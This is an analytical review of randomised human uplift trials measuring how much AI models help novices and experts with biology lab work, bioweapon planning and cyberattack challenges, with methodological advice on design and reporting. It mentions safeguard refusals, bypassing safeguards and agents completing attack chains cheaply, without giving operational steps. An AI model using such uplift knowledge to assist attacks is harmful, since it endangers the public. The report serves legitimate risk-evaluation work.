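In Meta's hacking study, reported in *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), all 62 volunteers were Meta employees who worked for an hour with a search engine and then for an hour with the search engine and the model Llama 3 405B. They attempted different challenges in the two hours, so a change in performance could reflect the model, practice, tiredness or a difference in difficulty between the challenges. Meta could have separated these explanations by using a crossover design, in which volunteers are randomly assigned to use the model in the first or second hour, and by varying which challenge came first.

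Researchers also have to prevent anyone from influencing who is assigned to which group. In the laboratory trial, an independent statistician used random numbers that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes at regular intervals. The team had registered in advance the times whose numbers it would use, so nobody could repeat the draw until it gave a convenient result, and outsiders can check it. The study staff never had access to the list of assignments.

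### Fixing the model version and the safeguards

Unlike a drug, an online model can change during a trial, because the company can update it at any time. One practitioner planned a cybersecurity study around models that could run code and install tools. The team then noticed that nominally the same model had begun to refuse more requests, and they could no longer get the earlier version. The practitioner said that unnoticed updates during a three-month study would leave researchers comparing unlike things.

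How much a model update harms a trial depends on who receives it. If some participants get the new version before others, people in the same arm receive different treatments. If the whole arm gets it at once, the comparison with the control arm remains fair, but the result describes a changing product. Hong's team openly took the second approach, giving the whole LLM group access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. The result therefore applies to the best models available in the summer of 2025 and cannot be attributed to any one of them.

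The proposed remedy is for developers to guarantee access to a fixed, numbered version for the length of a study. Researchers then depend on the developer's cooperation, and they may finish with a precise result about a model that few people still use. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reported in May on a trial that ended in January. Four weeks later, many of the same researchers published *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that the agents of April 2026 had made hacking skills much more widely available than the models of 2025 had.

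Safeguards are also part of the version being tested. Aguirre's team left them on, and half of the participants with AI encountered refusals. Of those, 40% needed three or more follow-up requests. A small effect in such a trial may mean either that the model lacked useful information or that the safeguards blocked it. Testing without safeguards removes this ambiguity but usually requires the developer's help. Researchers who leave safeguards on should at least count the refusals.

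### Keeping AI out of the control arm

Control participants may benefit from AI without using it themselves, for example when a colleague passes on a template that a model wrote. This spillover, like contamination, makes the arms more alike and usually hides part of the effect.

Both problems predate AI trials. *A scoping review of the problems and solutions associated with contamination*, which covers mental health trials, found that typically about one in eight control participants had received the treatment. But anyone with a phone can open a chatbot, whereas a patient in a drug trial usually cannot get the drug elsewhere.

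Hong's team enforced its ban on AI by issuing its own laptops and phones, installing firewalls on the devices and the network, and putting the two arms in separate rooms. It also blocked email and messaging, and let participants read online forums but not post. Such measures are expensive, make the setting less like ordinary life, and are hard to keep up in a long study of people at work. Where participants share an office or a classroom, researchers can assign whole groups to one condition, which limits spillover but usually takes more participants.

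Paying participants a bonus for success may make their motivation closer to a real attacker's, but it also gives control participants a reason to cheat.

### Correcting for contamination: a worked example

Suppose a trial has 1,000 people in each arm. In the treatment arm, 90% use AI, compared with 20% in the control arm. The success rate is 7 percentage points higher in the treatment arm.

The 7-point difference is between everyone assigned to each arm (an intention-to-treat analysis), so it measures the effect of offering access. It understates AI's effect on the people who use it, because 200 people in the control arm used AI and 100 in the treatment arm did not.

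It is safer to keep everyone in the analysis, in their assigned arms, than to drop participants who broke the rules or regroup people by what they actually used. Sussman and Hayward (2010) reject both alternatives in *An IV for the RCT*. The control participants who turn to AI may be the most ambitious or the most stuck, and without them the arms are no longer comparable. Practitioners told Paskov and colleagues about offering an amnesty after the study, so that participants could admit to using AI and researchers could exclude their data. It is safer to use these admissions to estimate the contamination.

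The correction relies on chance having given both arms the same mix of people. About 20% would use AI in either arm and 10% would use it in neither. The other 70% use it only if assigned to it. People whose use is the same in both arms should do equally well in both, so they add nothing to the difference. The 70 extra successes per 1,000 people must therefore come from the 700 whose use depended on assignment:

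7 / (0.9 − 0.2) = 10 percentage points

The result is the complier average causal effect. The confidence interval widens by roughly the same factor, so the correction cannot make an inconclusive result conclusive. For example, an interval from −1 to 15 points becomes about −1.4 to 21.4, which still includes zero.

It depends on five assumptions, which *Intermediate outcomes in randomized clinical trials* and other medical papers discuss:

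- Chance alone decided who was in which arm.
- Assignment changed how many people used AI. If it hardly did, the calculation divides by a number close to zero and the answer is unstable.
- Nobody's result depended on another person's assignment, which rules out spillover.
- Nobody did the reverse of what they were told, using AI only if assigned to go without it.
- Assignment affected success only through the use of AI.

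The last assumption is doubtful when people know which arm they are in, as *Mendelian randomization with a binary exposure variable* notes of trials in general. If just knowing they had AI encouraged people enough to raise the treatment arm's success rate by 1 point, only 6 of the 7 points would come from using it, and the corrected effect would be 6 / 0.7, or about 8.6 points. The calculation also treats use as all or nothing. A control participant who secretly asks the model a few questions would probably use it far more if assigned to the treatment arm, so some of the 7 points may come from such people, and the 10-point estimate may be too high.

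Hidden AI use in the control arm, by contrast, makes the estimated effect too small. If 40% of the control arm used AI but only half of them admitted it, the correct divisor is 0.5 and the effect is 14 points.

In the laboratory trial, 4 of the 76 control participants reported using AI, none in more than a quarter of sessions. Excluding them did not change the conclusions. Even if all four had used AI in every session, the measured effect would have been only about a twentieth smaller than the real one. Contamination does not explain why the trial found no significant difference, unless many other control participants concealed their use.

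Which figure matters depends on the decision. A firm that wants to know what will happen if it offers staff a model needs the 7-point figure. For misuse, the 10-point effect of actual use is more relevant, since an attacker who wants help will use the model. But that estimate applies only to people who use AI if assigned to it and not otherwise. The trial provides little evidence about people who would use AI regardless of assignment, and determined attackers may resemble this group most.

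### Expectations and blinding

People in an uplift trial know whether they have a chatbot, whereas a placebo can keep patients in a drug trial from knowing which treatment they have. People with the chatbot may try harder because they expect to do well, or relax because they expect the model to do the work. People without it may get discouraged, or work harder to prove they can manage.

Participants' expectations belong in the result if researchers want to know what happens when a company releases a model, because real users also know that they have one. Those expectations distort the result if researchers want to know how good the model's help is, or to compare studies that described AI to participants in different ways.

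Researchers can reduce the problem by giving both arms the same interface, with the AI features switched off in one, and by measuring effort and mood. Hong and colleagues found similar levels of effort and frustration in the two arms, which is somewhat reassuring. But between the second and eighth weeks, control participants became more convinced that LLMs would have helped them, while participants with LLMs came to see them as less helpful.

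The people who judge the results can be kept from knowing which participants had AI. In the laboratory trial, participants submitted samples under code names, and two couriers who took no part in the assessment mixed the samples from both arms before passing them on. Written work is harder to disguise, because a grader may recognise a model's style. The guidelines recommend shuffling the texts, removing identifying data and checking how well graders agree. These measures require extra staff and don't address the participants' own expectations.

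### Dropouts and people who refuse to work without AI

In the laboratory trial, 12 control participants and 13 LLM users left early or missed too many sessions. The numbers were similar, but people's reasons may have differed between the arms.

A newer difficulty is that people may refuse to be in the control arm. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, began a study of experienced programmers in August 2025 (METR, 2026). The programmers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 people, but concluded that the results were unreliable.

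Some programmers declined to join METR's study because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. Because these choices came before random assignment, the comparison was still fair for the remaining tasks, but the study missed many of the people and tasks that AI would probably have helped most. METR therefore thinks its estimate of the time saved is too low. It had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably led more programmers to decline.

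Other choices, made after assignment, did damage the comparison. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI.

METR is considering several new designs. More people might accept the control condition if experiments were shorter and better paid, but such experiments cost more per hour and cannot show slow effects. Setting the tasks would stop people from choosing them selectively, but would make the work less realistic. Assigning each programmer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also remove the choice of tasks, but even more people might refuse, and the study would need more participants.

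### Reporting under secrecy

Readers often cannot tell what researchers did. One practitioner complained that a developer's report may not make clear whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they sat a multiple-choice exam or planned a whole operation. The interviewees expected that three of the 16 studies would not be published, for commercial or security reasons.

Paskov and colleagues describe a compromise in which the public gets enough detail to interpret the result, while approved readers also see the sensitive parts. The public then has to trust those readers. Outside researchers can also ask for a contract that guarantees their right to publish, though a team that depends on a company for access to its model may have little power to insist on it.

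The guidelines link the strength of a claim to how far others can check it. At the lowest level, researchers state what they did. Above that, they share data and code, and then an independent party confirms that the material is complete and works. The strongest support comes from other teams repeating the analysis or the study. The guidelines cite a large social science project in which 74% of reanalyses of the same data reached the original conclusion, but only 34% came close to the original estimate. Hong's team published its plans, its analysis code and the program that assigned participants.

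### A checklist for reading a published summary

A summary that leaves out one of these points may still describe a sound trial, but the reader should then rely on it less.

- What could each arm use, for how long, and which model versions did participants have? Were the safeguards on?
- Did chance decide who had the model? If everyone worked both with and without it, did chance decide the order?
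- How many people were in each arm, how many succeeded, and how wide is the confidence interval?
- Did the researchers register the main outcome before the trial, and is it the one in the headline?
- How many people left each arm, and how did the analysis count them?
- How many control participants used AI, and how do the researchers know? How many people in the treatment arm actually used it?
- Did the graders know whose work had involved AI?
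- Who paid for the trial, who supplied the model, and who could have stopped publication?

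## What the biology trials found

Language models have helped people far more with written biology problems than in the one large trial in a working laboratory. This gap matters because most evidence about newer models comes from written tests.

### The first studies, in 2024

Two studies from January 2024 tested people on written tasks. At RAND, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest had 36 people, in teams of three, plan a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two LLMs. The plans' average scores were slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with the other than with the internet alone, but neither difference was statistically significant. With only a dozen plans, the study could have detected only a very large effect. The teams used public versions of the models, which refused some of their requests.

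OpenAI tested 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students on written questions about creating a biological threat. Biologists with access to GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale, and students with access scored 0.25 points higher, but these differences were not statistically significant either. Refusals are less likely to explain this result, because OpenAI supplied a research version of the model with weaker safeguards. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest, since the models they tested are many generations old.

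### The Active Site trial

By early 2025, models were outscoring biologists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties, according to a METR post (2026) by one of the laboratory trial's authors. It was still unclear whether a beginner with such a model could do the laboratory work.

Hong and colleagues tested this between June and August 2025 at Active Site, a research non-profit. Of their 153 participants, 81% were undergraduates and about half had a background in biological subjects, though hardly any had much laboratory experience. Each could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They worked alone and could try each task as often as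 they liked. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the newest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

Three core tasks imitated the essential steps in producing a virus: growing cells, assembling DNA and making a harmless virus. Participants also did a warm-up task with pipettes and a measurement task that could follow the core tasks.

| Task | Internet and LLMs (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
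|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Pipetting | 63 (81.8%) | 59 (77.6%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 53 (68.8%) | 42 (55.3%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 12 (15.6%) | 14 (18.4%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Making a harmless virus (core) | 14 (18.2%) | 9 (11.8%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 8 (10.4%) | 5 (6.6%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |

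### What the main result supports

The team had registered completion of all three core tasks as its main outcome and assigned participants to each arm at random, so this result deserves the most trust. It supports the narrow conclusion that few beginners could finish the work in eight weeks, even with access to the models of mid-2025. Allowing for chance, the completion rate in the LLM arm was probably below 13%.

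The result is too imprecise to show that the models made no difference. One more completion in the LLM arm would have made the two arms nearly equal. The confidence interval for the risk ratio includes both a completion rate three-quarters lower than the control arm's and one more than two and a half times as high.

The LLM arm did better on four of the five separate tasks, but none of these differences was significant among all participants. The difference in growing cells came closest to significance. Half of the LLM arm had succeeded by day 31, compared with day 45 for the control arm, and LLM users typically needed three attempts instead of four. The team tested several secondary outcomes without adjusting for how many it tested, so at least one was more likely to look impressive by chance.

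The results for individual tasks also depend on one another. Participants chose how to divide their time, and they could start on the virus only after they had successfully grown cells. Some of the LLM arm's lead in making the virus may therefore come from more participants reaching that task, or reaching it sooner, rather than from better help with the task itself.

### What the pooled estimate supports

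Participants completed so few tasks that analysing each task alone would have given very uncertain estimates. After the trial, Hong and colleagues therefore decided to combine the evidence from all five tasks in a statistical model. They assumed that the effects of LLM access on the different tasks are related, so the model pulls each uncertain estimate towards the average across tasks. The model also allows for differences in ability, because someone who succeeds at one task is more likely to succeed at another.

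In the statistical model, LLM access multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.42. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, meaning the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range if the model's assumptions are right. The estimated probability of any benefit is 85.5%. If 12% of people could do a task with the internet alone, multiplying that rate by 1.42 would raise it to about 17%.

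The same model estimates the effect on completing all three core tasks at 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This estimate is above 1, even though fewer LLM users than controls completed all three, because the model also uses other results from the trial, where the LLM arm did better. Multiplying 1.42 by itself three times would not give the effect on the whole workflow.

How far to trust this result depends on whether the effects on different tasks are related. Pipetting and growing cells account for 217 of the 279 successes in the trial, and help with growing cells may not carry over to assembling DNA, where the LLM arm did slightly worse. The data do little to settle the question, because a model that estimated each task's effect separately predicted results left out of the fitting almost as well as the chosen model did (−310.8 compared with −309.0, where higher is better).

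The best guess from the pooled analysis is a modest benefit, and a very large one is unlikely. The interval includes 1, so the analysis does not establish that there was any benefit. The upper limit describes an average beginner under the conditions of the trial. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate, since people may become better at using models and developers may build easier tools on top of them.

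### What the step-by-step analysis supports

The LLM arm led at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, which suggests that models helped beginners get started and get further. However, some of these steps, such as starting a task or requesting any materials, measure activity more than competence. In the DNA task, LLM users made their first request sooner than controls, but the two arms requested the correct materials at similar rates.

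The milestones that the team had registered in advance for the four later tasks are a useful check on this. The LLM arm did better on three:

- For growing cells, 75.3% of the LLM arm and 64.5% of the control arm reached the milestone.
- For assembling DNA, the figures were 28.6% and 23.7%.
- For measuring RNA, they were 18.2% and 9.2%.

The two arms did about equally well at making the virus, at 13.0% and 13.2%. The later step-by-step analysis used an easier threshold for this step, and the LLM arm did better by that measure. None of the four milestone differences was significant.

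Some participants also met the final standard for the task without reaching the virus milestone. Ten LLM users reached the milestone, but 14 met the final standard, which the team had lowered after the trial. This shows how hard it is to define good intermediate measures before many people have attempted the task.

### How participants used the models

Participants in the LLM arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Hong and colleagues found that models gave them usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. In the DNA task, participants needed the models to analyse sequences and recommend specific materials, but the models often made errors that a beginner would struggle to notice.

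Some participants hardly used the models, while others exchanged up to 1.4 million tokens with them (a token is a word or part of a word). Heavier users were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. The team takes this as evidence against a simple link between more use and more success. But the interval for the odds ratio is wide (0.71 to 2.73), and the amount of use was not randomly assigned. People who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit.

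Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Hong and colleagues suggest that some laboratory skills, such as keeping samples sterile or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. If so, the results could change as models get better at showing people what to do or at watching them do it.

### The study by Scale AI and SecureBio

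Zhang and colleagues, mainly from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, tested novices with and without LLMs on written and computational problems. The problems came from eight question sets, with time limits of 90 minutes to 13 hours per problem. Overall, novices with LLMs had an accuracy of over 17%, compared with about 5% for those without, and had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly.

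The gains were large on most sets. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, novices scored 27.7% with LLMs and 5.1% without. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 41.3% and 10.4%. On one programming problem, the averages were 77.8% and 16.7%, but nobody in either condition scored any points on a second one. The three sets of multiple-answer questions required every correct option for full credit, which partly explains the low scores. People with LLMs also did better on a measure that gave credit for partly correct answers.

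Ten of the study's 57 participants gave most of the answers, because they alone answered the questions in six of the eight sets. They alternated between working with and without LLMs in a fixed pattern, so the problems they did with LLMs were not chosen at random. The other 47, who could program, worked on the two computational sets, and the researchers randomly assigned each of them to work with or without LLMs. The reliance on ten people and the fixed pattern make the study weaker than its precise statistics suggest, especially as a guide to how novices differ from one another. Even so, these flaws can't easily explain the differences between results with and without LLMs, which are large and consistent across the question sets.

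Models alone often did better than novices using them. On a test of molecular biology techniques, models alone scored 49.2% and novices with LLMs 25.3%. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions, the scores were 60.5% and 42.2%. Participants were free to submit whatever the models told them, so they must often have failed to ask the right question or rejected good advice. Zhang and colleagues reported that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. This was only an association, but it is consistent with the models' higher scores when working alone.

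The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. Novices with LLMs scored 27.8% on its biology questions, compared with 21.1% for the best model alone. However, a few participants found questions from this exam posted in full online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early. The result is therefore poor evidence that a novice with a model does better than the model alone.

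The finding that 89.6% of participants had little difficulty with safeguards is at best a rough measure of how well the safeguards worked. It comes from an automated reading of participants' notes about their work, and means only that those notes showed no sign of difficulty. The same automated reading recorded model refusals for 22.1% of participants in the control condition, who had no access to a model.

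### Why the written and laboratory results differ

Neither the models nor their safeguards can explain why the written study found a larger effect than the laboratory study. Both studies gave people the leading models of mid-2025, and those in the written study had the stronger safeguards. The effects are also somewhat closer than "four times as accurate" and "no significant difference" suggest. As risk ratios, they are about 3.4 for written problems and 1.4 for a typical laboratory task, though the laboratory figure is quite uncertain.

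Part of the remaining gap between written tests and laboratory work arises because a model can answer a written question by itself, and the person only has to submit the answer. In a laboratory, the person has to turn good advice into the right action at every stage. Mistakes there are also more serious, because one can ruin several days of work instead of losing a single mark.

Time probably matters too. Most of the written questions had a 90-minute limit, which is very little for someone who has to learn the vocabulary first. Laboratory participants had up to 156 hours, which gave the control arm time to find the same information more slowly. More than half of its members learned to grow cells without AI.

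One result from the written study supports this explanation. LLMs helped novices on every problem set except the longest, a virology design task, where they scored 53.4% with LLMs and 58.2% without. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper behind the problem, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed much of the models' advantage because nobody had to search for the key source. The evidence is tentative because only about 15 people did the task and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

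The two groups of novices also differed. Some participants in the written study had tested language models or written prompts for them before. The laboratory participants had four hours of training, and many never used features that might have helped.

The trial's results only partly fit the common explanation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people acquire through practice and struggle to put into words. Growing cells was thought to depend heavily on such knowledge, yet it was the core task with the strongest evidence that LLMs helped. Assembling DNA involves a lot of computer work, but LLM users did no better at it, partly because the models gave them incorrect sequences. Models that make fewer such errors could therefore help more with laboratory work even if they are no better at teaching physical skills.

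### The Los Alamos pilot

The only other laboratory trial with detailed public results is much smaller. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience attempted a common three-day procedure with harmless bacteria. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with the model completed the procedure on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it.

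If the model had no effect, a gap at least this large in its favour would still arise about 26% of the time, so the result is compatible with substantial uplift or with none. Most failures came on the second day. After a second attempt, four people with the model had succeeded. The paper gives the control group's total as three but describes only two successes, one on each attempt.

Experts also stepped in when participants got stuck, so the totals are a weaker measure of what people could do alone. The researchers concluded that the task was too easy to reveal much uplift, because people without AI could mostly complete it. The main outcome in the Active Site trial was too hard, and hardly anyone in either arm achieved it.

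The pilot is more useful for its observations and advice on design. In early sessions, participants tried a version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had none. The later model, o1, seemed to avoid this problem, but some participants said its long answers slowed them down.

The researchers recommend dividing a procedure into independent segments, so that someone who fails at one can still attempt the next. This would have helped in Active Site's trial, where people who could not grow cells never got to try making the virus. They also argue that small studies should aim to explain how a model helps or misleads people, because they are unlikely to reach statistical significance. That is reasonable advice for a pilot, but a decision about risk still needs an estimate of how much the model helps, which only a larger trial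 can provide.

### Anthropic's trials

The system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models contain some of the few uplift trials from developers. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) reviewed seven companies and credited only Anthropic with such a trial in biology. It evidently did not count OpenAI's older study of GPT-4.

In a trial reported in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. Zhang and colleagues describe the uplift as notable and the sample as extremely small. After this and other tests, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Opus 4 gave dangerous help to people with basic technical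 training.

Anthropic later moved to people with more expertise. The biologists in its trial of Claude Mythos Preview had PhDs but no background in weapons or defence, and they had 16 hours to write the virus protocol. Anthropic reports these averages, out of 18 possible critical failures:

| Who wrote the protocols | Number of protocols | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (earlier trial) | 10 | 5.6 |
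| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone as an agent | 5 | 4.0 |

Biologists with Mythos Preview wrote significantly better protocols than the six who had only the internet, which is evidence that the model helps trained people with written work. Anthropic had said beforehand that an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures would be notable, and the Mythos Preview group averaged well above that. Its best protocol had two critical failures, as did the best one written with Opus 4.6.

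Comparisons between the models are less reliable. Biologists with Opus 4.6 made more critical failures on average than those with the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been worse at this task, but the groups were small, and the Opus 4.5 group had four days to use its 16 hours while the Opus 4.6 group had three. Small groups and different schedules can apparently produce a difference of one failure, so the gap of 1.3 failures between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview is weak evidence of progress.

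The agent's results are similar to those of the novices in the study by Scale AI and SecureBio. Working alone, Mythos Preview did about as well as trained biologists who used it. Five runs are too few for a precise comparison, but they suggest that people added little to the model's performance on this written task. As models improve, trials of written work may increasingly measure how well people pass on a model's answer.

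Anthropic also asked ten biologists with PhDs to spend up to 16 hours planning a catastrophic biological scenario with Mythos Preview. The graders found no plan that was both likely to succeed and much improved by the model. In some cases, the model elaborated on a user's unworkable idea without challenging it. All ten participants had the model, so the exercise cannot show how they would have done without it.

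For Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied on expert ratings and the five-team exercise on crop disease. The biology experts gave the model a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning it saved them significant time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. Those who had also tested its predecessor, Mythos 5, rated the new model the same or lower. In the team exercise, the best team without specialists outscored one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of the nine participants who gave ratings thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

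These are opinions about uplift, and there was no comparison group working without the model to check them against. An expert may overestimate the time saved or miss an error that would have caused serious problems later. Anthropic's reviewers found that users who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its mistakes, while others let them into their later work. A controlled trial would show how often that happens and how much it matters. MCNAIR, which published the outside critique of the tests of Mythos 5.1, has urged Anthropic to run larger evaluations with human participants and to work with third parties on new ones.

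### Newer models and experts in the laboratory

Models have improved considerably on written tests since the Active Site trial. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Anthropic reports a score of 58% for Mythos 5.1 working alone. Human experts average about 22%, and novices in the study by Scale AI and SecureBio scored 27.7% using mid-2025 models. These comparisons are approximate because the test has had different versions. Nobody appears to have published a trial showing whether the improvement carries over to beginners' work in the lab.

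There also appears to be no public randomised trial of experts doing laboratory work with and without AI. This is a serious gap, because experts may get dangerous help from models before novices do. Trials of written protocols cannot show whether a model would help experts do laboratory work faster or do work they could not have done before.

Cost only partly explains the shortage of trials. According to METR, the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, between the estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The trial also took four people more than a year of full-time work, and four new frontier models came out while it was running. Unlike a trial, a written test can be rerun on each new model, but models now become too capable for such tests within months. Once a team has recruited participants for a trial, adding another model costs comparatively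 little, so METR's author proposes large trials about twice a year, each covering several models, to check whether the quicker written tests are still a good guide.

Besides being harder to recruit for, trials with experts would be harder to design, because original research can't be judged against an established protocol. The experts' work could itself be dangerous, so it would need stricter oversight than the harmless tasks at Active Site. METR's author recommends starting pilots now, because researchers will probably need several attempts to get the methods right.

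## What the cybersecurity and software trials found

Hacking and programming happen entirely on a computer, so an AI agent (a model that can run programs and act on the results) can sometimes do the whole job itself. In biology, a person who gets a protocol from a model still has to carry it out in a laboratory. Agents improved so fast in early 2026 that a trial of AI help with hacking was out of date before its results appeared.

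### RAND's trial of chatbots

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) commissioned RAND to measure how much AI helps people below expert level carry out cyberattacks. Aguirre and colleagues ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026 with 157 participants, ranging from novices to more technical people, including a few with a background in security. Half had chatbots running leading 2025 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the other half had no AI. The tasks formed three "attack chains", each a series of questions leading through a complete attack on a practice system.

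Access to AI made little measurable difference to how many people completed a chain. Most estimates were not statistically significant, and hardly anyone in either arm finished the harder chains, even with eight hours to work on them. Completion was also low in both arms of the Active Site trial.

On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. This is consistent with AI narrowing gaps in skill, but the trial was too small to establish it. If half the participants were novices, each arm had about 39 of them, and the 95% confidence interval for their gain would extend roughly 20 points in either direction. The interval for the 13-point difference between the two groups' gains would be wider.

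Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain, an effect Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think AI gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue, but did not help equally with every later step. Some of that motivation may have come just from knowing they had AI. Early help matters for misuse even if few people finish, because it could increase the number who try.

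Novices who completed a challenge finished 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast, though these differences were not significant either. The figures also leave out everyone who failed. If AI enabled weaker participants to finish, they probably took longer than the few capable participants who finished without it, so the true time saving could be larger.

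The models' safeguards were on, and frequent refusals made participants less efficient. The results therefore probably understate how much the same models could help someone who had bypassed the safeguards.

### The re-test with an agent

After the trial, Sperisen and colleagues gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. It solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers included no meaningful knowledge of hacking in their instructions and stepped in only when processes stopped responding. RAND published the trial on 28 May 2026, but the re-test measured what agents could do in April.

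Even recent assessments had not anticipated this change. According to TechInformed's *AI still can’t run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans*, the International AI Safety Report 2026 had concluded that AI could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without people. But tests of models working alone had already shown rapid progress. UK AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on two simulated networks, one requiring 32 steps and the other 7. Each time the researchers multiplied the computing power a model could use by the same factor, performance rose by a similar amount, with no sign of a limit. An agent may therefore fail a test only because the testers gave it too little computing power.

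The re-test does not show that the original trial was wrong about the chatbots of 2025. It also cannot separate the effect of better models from the effect of letting them act instead of only giving advice, because both changed at once. In one case, a model used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, so the two did not start from the same point. Sperisen and colleagues treat this case as a warning about systems that have been only partly repaired.

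The practice systems had no defenders to notice an attack and respond. Sperisen and colleagues call for tests that include defenders, and point out that AI may also be making defenders more effective. But the human trial had the same limits, so these limits do not explain why the agent did so much better than people with chatbots.

Researchers running a trial of computer tasks should test current agents on the same tasks just before publication, so that readers can see whether the result still applies to the tools in use. This costs less than $20, far less than recruiting 157 people.

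### What uplift means when a person only starts the agent

If an agent can finish a task alone, a novice's chance of success depends mainly on whether they can get the agent running, so a trial would mostly measure their ability to install software. Suppose 5% of novices can do a task unaided, 80% can install and start an agent, and the agent succeeds 90% of the time. About 72% of novices will then succeed with AI (0.8 × 0.9), however little they know about hacking, which is an uplift of 67 percentage points.

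RAND's researchers started the agent themselves, so they did not measure whether novices could set it up. They acknowledge that some people would find the installation daunting, though a chatbot can help with it. A short trial could measure this by giving novices the agent and counting how many get it to work.

Success rates also leave out much of what agents change. The harm from cyberattacks depends on how many people attack, how often they do so and how many attempts succeed. At RAND's prices, $1,000 would pay for at least 50 attempts at the full set of challenges, and one person could run several at a time. In such cases, uplift is better defined as the change in what a person can achieve with a given amount of money and attention. Researchers would then report the success rate, the cost of each success and how often someone had to intervene.

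Trials of people working with AI are still necessary for tasks that agents often fail. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. The rate was 79% for monitoring the training of models but 25% for writing the code that serves them to users. When agents fail this often, the outcome still depends on whether a person can spot and fix the failure. People can also make the results worse, as the biology novices did when they scored below the model alone.

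### Testing the same people with and without AI

A small study can get more data from its participants with a crossover design, in which everyone works both with and without AI. *Decompiling the Synergy*, which Basque, Doria and colleagues presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, used this design to study reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its original code. Security staff do this to analyze malicious software, for example.

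The 48 participants, half of them self-described novices and half self-described experts, each analysed two programs. They had LLM tools for only one of the programs, chosen at random, and the order was also random. Participants wrote an explanation of each program, which two researchers independently marked out of 8. The researchers gave identical marks to 82 of the 96 explanations.

The gain in precision can be large. If n people each do one task with AI and one without, the variance of the estimated effect is:

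2σ² × (1 − ρ) / n

Here σ² is the variance of the scores, and ρ is the correlation between a person's two scores. With two separate groups of n people, the variance would be 2σ² / n. If ρ is 0.5, testing 48 people twice is as precise as testing 192 people once.

Basque and colleagues gave up this advantage by analysing the two sets of results as if they came from different people, which usually makes a real effect harder to detect. It would have been better to compare each person's two results and adjust for the program. Both novices and experts scored over a point higher on one program than on the other, although the team found no significant difference in difficulty in the work done without LLMs.

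The main outcome was points scored per minute. With LLM tools, novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07, a 98% increase based on the unrounded rates. Elsewhere the paper gives novices' unaided rate as 0.06, but the scores beside that figure match the averages for all sessions, so the 0.06 probably mixes work with and without LLMs. Measuring points per minute favours people who collect a few easy points and stop early.

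Experts showed no significant change, though they worked faster on some standard parts of the programs and slower on some unusual ones. Novices with LLMs did not differ significantly from experts, but with 24 people in each group, this does not show that they had caught up. Three participants described a nonexistent security flaw that a model had suggested. The participants used older models such as GPT-4o, so these results are more useful for designing studies than for judging current tools.

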